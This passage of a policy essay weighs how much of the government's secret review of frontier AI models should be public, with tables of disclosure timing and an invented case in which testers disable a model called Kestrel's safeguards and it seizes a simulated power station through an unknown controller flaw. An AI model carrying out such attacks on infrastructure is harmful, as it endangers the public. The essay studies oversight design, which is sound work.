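| Method of attacking codes now in use | Great | Small, since the remedy is known | When most systems have moved to new codes |
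| Names of those codes | Some | Deciding what to replace first | When the most important systems have moved |
| Procedure for reviewing models | Little, apart from details such as storage sites | Planning purchases and releases | No secrecy needed for most of it |
| Number of models officials have held back | Almost none | Judging how often a product might be delayed | No secrecy needed |

The names of the affected codes are the hardest information to classify as public or secret, because they would help both attackers and defenders. Officials could tell operators of critical systems first and everyone else later, which is apparently close to what happened when Cloudflare was briefed. But smaller organizations would have to guess in the meantime, so the head start needs a time limit.

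The number of models held back is the easiest information to justify publishing, because a count would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer, but it is not public. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares its hidden scrutiny to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or say who told him, so the claim is hard to assess. If it is true, officials have intervened more often than the public cases of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models suggest.

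Asking when secrecy should end also helps test the other two answers. Most dangerous facts about an AI model stop being dangerous once companies repair the flaws or rivals catch up. An official who can't name an event that would end the secrecy may be protecting the government from criticism rather than the public from an attack.

### Designs that combine public and secret oversight

Along with her five questions about the framework, De Mooy proposed publishing the kinds of ability that send a model for review but classifying the tests. The public rule should be deliberately broad, because if every model above a public line gets the same review, nobody can infer from a review where the NSA has set its secret threshold. A broad rule would mean more reviews, many of them of harmless models. Another drawback is that the public would know a review had taken place but not whether the reviewers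 were competent.

Someone with clearance but no stake in the answer could check that. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested using federally funded research centers as independent assessors. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term research for a government sponsor. Their staff can hold clearances, and the centers don't sell products that compete with those they test. A center could repeat some of the NSA's tests, then write a classified report and a public one. This would cost money and take up scarce experts. Congress would also have to guarantee publication by law, because a center depends on its sponsor for most of its income, which limits its independence.

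The federation also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would take little effort, and a company without early access to a model could see which criteria it didn't meet. Vague criteria such as "importance to national security" would change very little, so officials would also have to give rejected applicants a reason.

Under CSET's approach, developers would publish their findings and give sensitive material to a government body. In California, by contrast, developers keep the unredacted originals of their published documents themselves. A government body with both versions could compare them and object when a company had removed something only because it was embarrassing. It would need technical staff able to make that judgment and secure storage, because the collected secrets would be an attractive target for theft. The body would still depend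 on developers' own tests, so this design works better alongside government testing than in place of it.

Officials could also be required to report their own actions to congressional committees. The NSA, for example, might have seven days to tell the relevant committees that it had restricted a model, extended a review or asked a company to pause research. The main drawback is some risk of leaks. Legislators would already know whether the reports of rejected models were true, but they could not tell voters, and they might do nothing, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did in 1947.

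All these arrangements leave some secrets with no end date. Under a fixed-delay rule, officials who withheld something would also set a date for its release, and only a different official could extend it, with written reasons. Anthropic used a short delay of this kind when it gave cryptographers two weeks with the lattice papers before publication. Longer delays are riskier because the date may arrive before everyone has made repairs. Extensions may also become automatic, as they did in effect for the patent secrecy orders that went unreviewed for decades. It is therefore better to tie release to an event such as a completed repair, with a calendar date as a limit in case nobody declares that the event has happened.

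Congress would have to write most of these duties into law to make them binding, and the disclosure bills it considered in 2026 dealt mainly with developers.

### How the designs would handle one model

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Kestrel, which meets the public rule for hacking ability. The model, deadlines and results in this example are invented. Government testers switch off Kestrel's safeguards and ask it to attack a simulated power station. In six of ten attempts, it takes control by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a common industrial controller.

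The testers should handle the flaw separately from their finding that Kestrel is good at discovering such flaws. The controller's manufacturer can repair the flaw, but the repair will not change Kestrel's ability to find others. The flaw needs to stay secret until some time after the repair, while the need to hide Kestrel's score ends no later than when customers can test the model themselves.

| Day | What happens | What legislators learn | What independent researchers learn | What the public learns |
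|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits Kestrel | Same as the public | Same as the public | A public register shows that another review has begun |
| 10 | Testers find the flaw and warn the manufacturer | Nothing yet | A research center with clearance begins repeating the test; others learn nothing | Nothing yet |
| 17 | The deadline for notifying committees arrives | The classified result and the officials' plans | Nothing new | Nothing yet |
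| 30 | Officials delay the release by 45 days | The full reasons | Same as the public | A model is on hold because of its hacking ability, for how long and under what law |
| 60 | The manufacturer issues a repair | Same as the public | Same as the public | The controller's name and a warning to install the repair |
| 75 | The developer releases Kestrel with safeguards | Any classified findings left out of the public report | They can test the released version | Kestrel's score, the test conditions and any changes to its safeguards |
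| 150 | The 90-day delay after the repair ends | Same as the public | Enough detail to repeat the attack | The same technical account |

Power companies that met the published criteria would get help earlier, perhaps from day 10, to protect their controllers while waiting for the repair. The public would know nothing about the danger for the first month. That seems acceptable, because most people could do nothing about it, and the companies able to act would already know.

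Under the arrangements of late 2026, the same events would look different to the public. The developer could decide whether to submit Kestrel. If it did, and officials asked it to wait 45 days, they would not have to tell anyone. California law would require the developer to report by day 75. The report might describe the result in general terms, but it would not have to explain the government's part in the delay.

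Publishing the details on day 150 would endanger the power stations that can't shut down to install a repair. An official could extend the delay to protect them, but the extension would have to be public so that people could tell whether such exceptions were justified or had become routine. The developer might also keep Kestrel for its own use and never release it. The public would then get a report only if the law set a deadline that didn't depend on release.

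If Kestrel had instead found a weakness in a common code, the technical details would have to stay secret for much longer. Officials could still announce the danger and the remedy by day 30, much as the NSA did in December, but they might have to withhold the name of the code for a year and the method for longer. The register, the notice to committees and the announcement of the delay could keep the same dates, because they describe what officials did and would not help anyone break the code.
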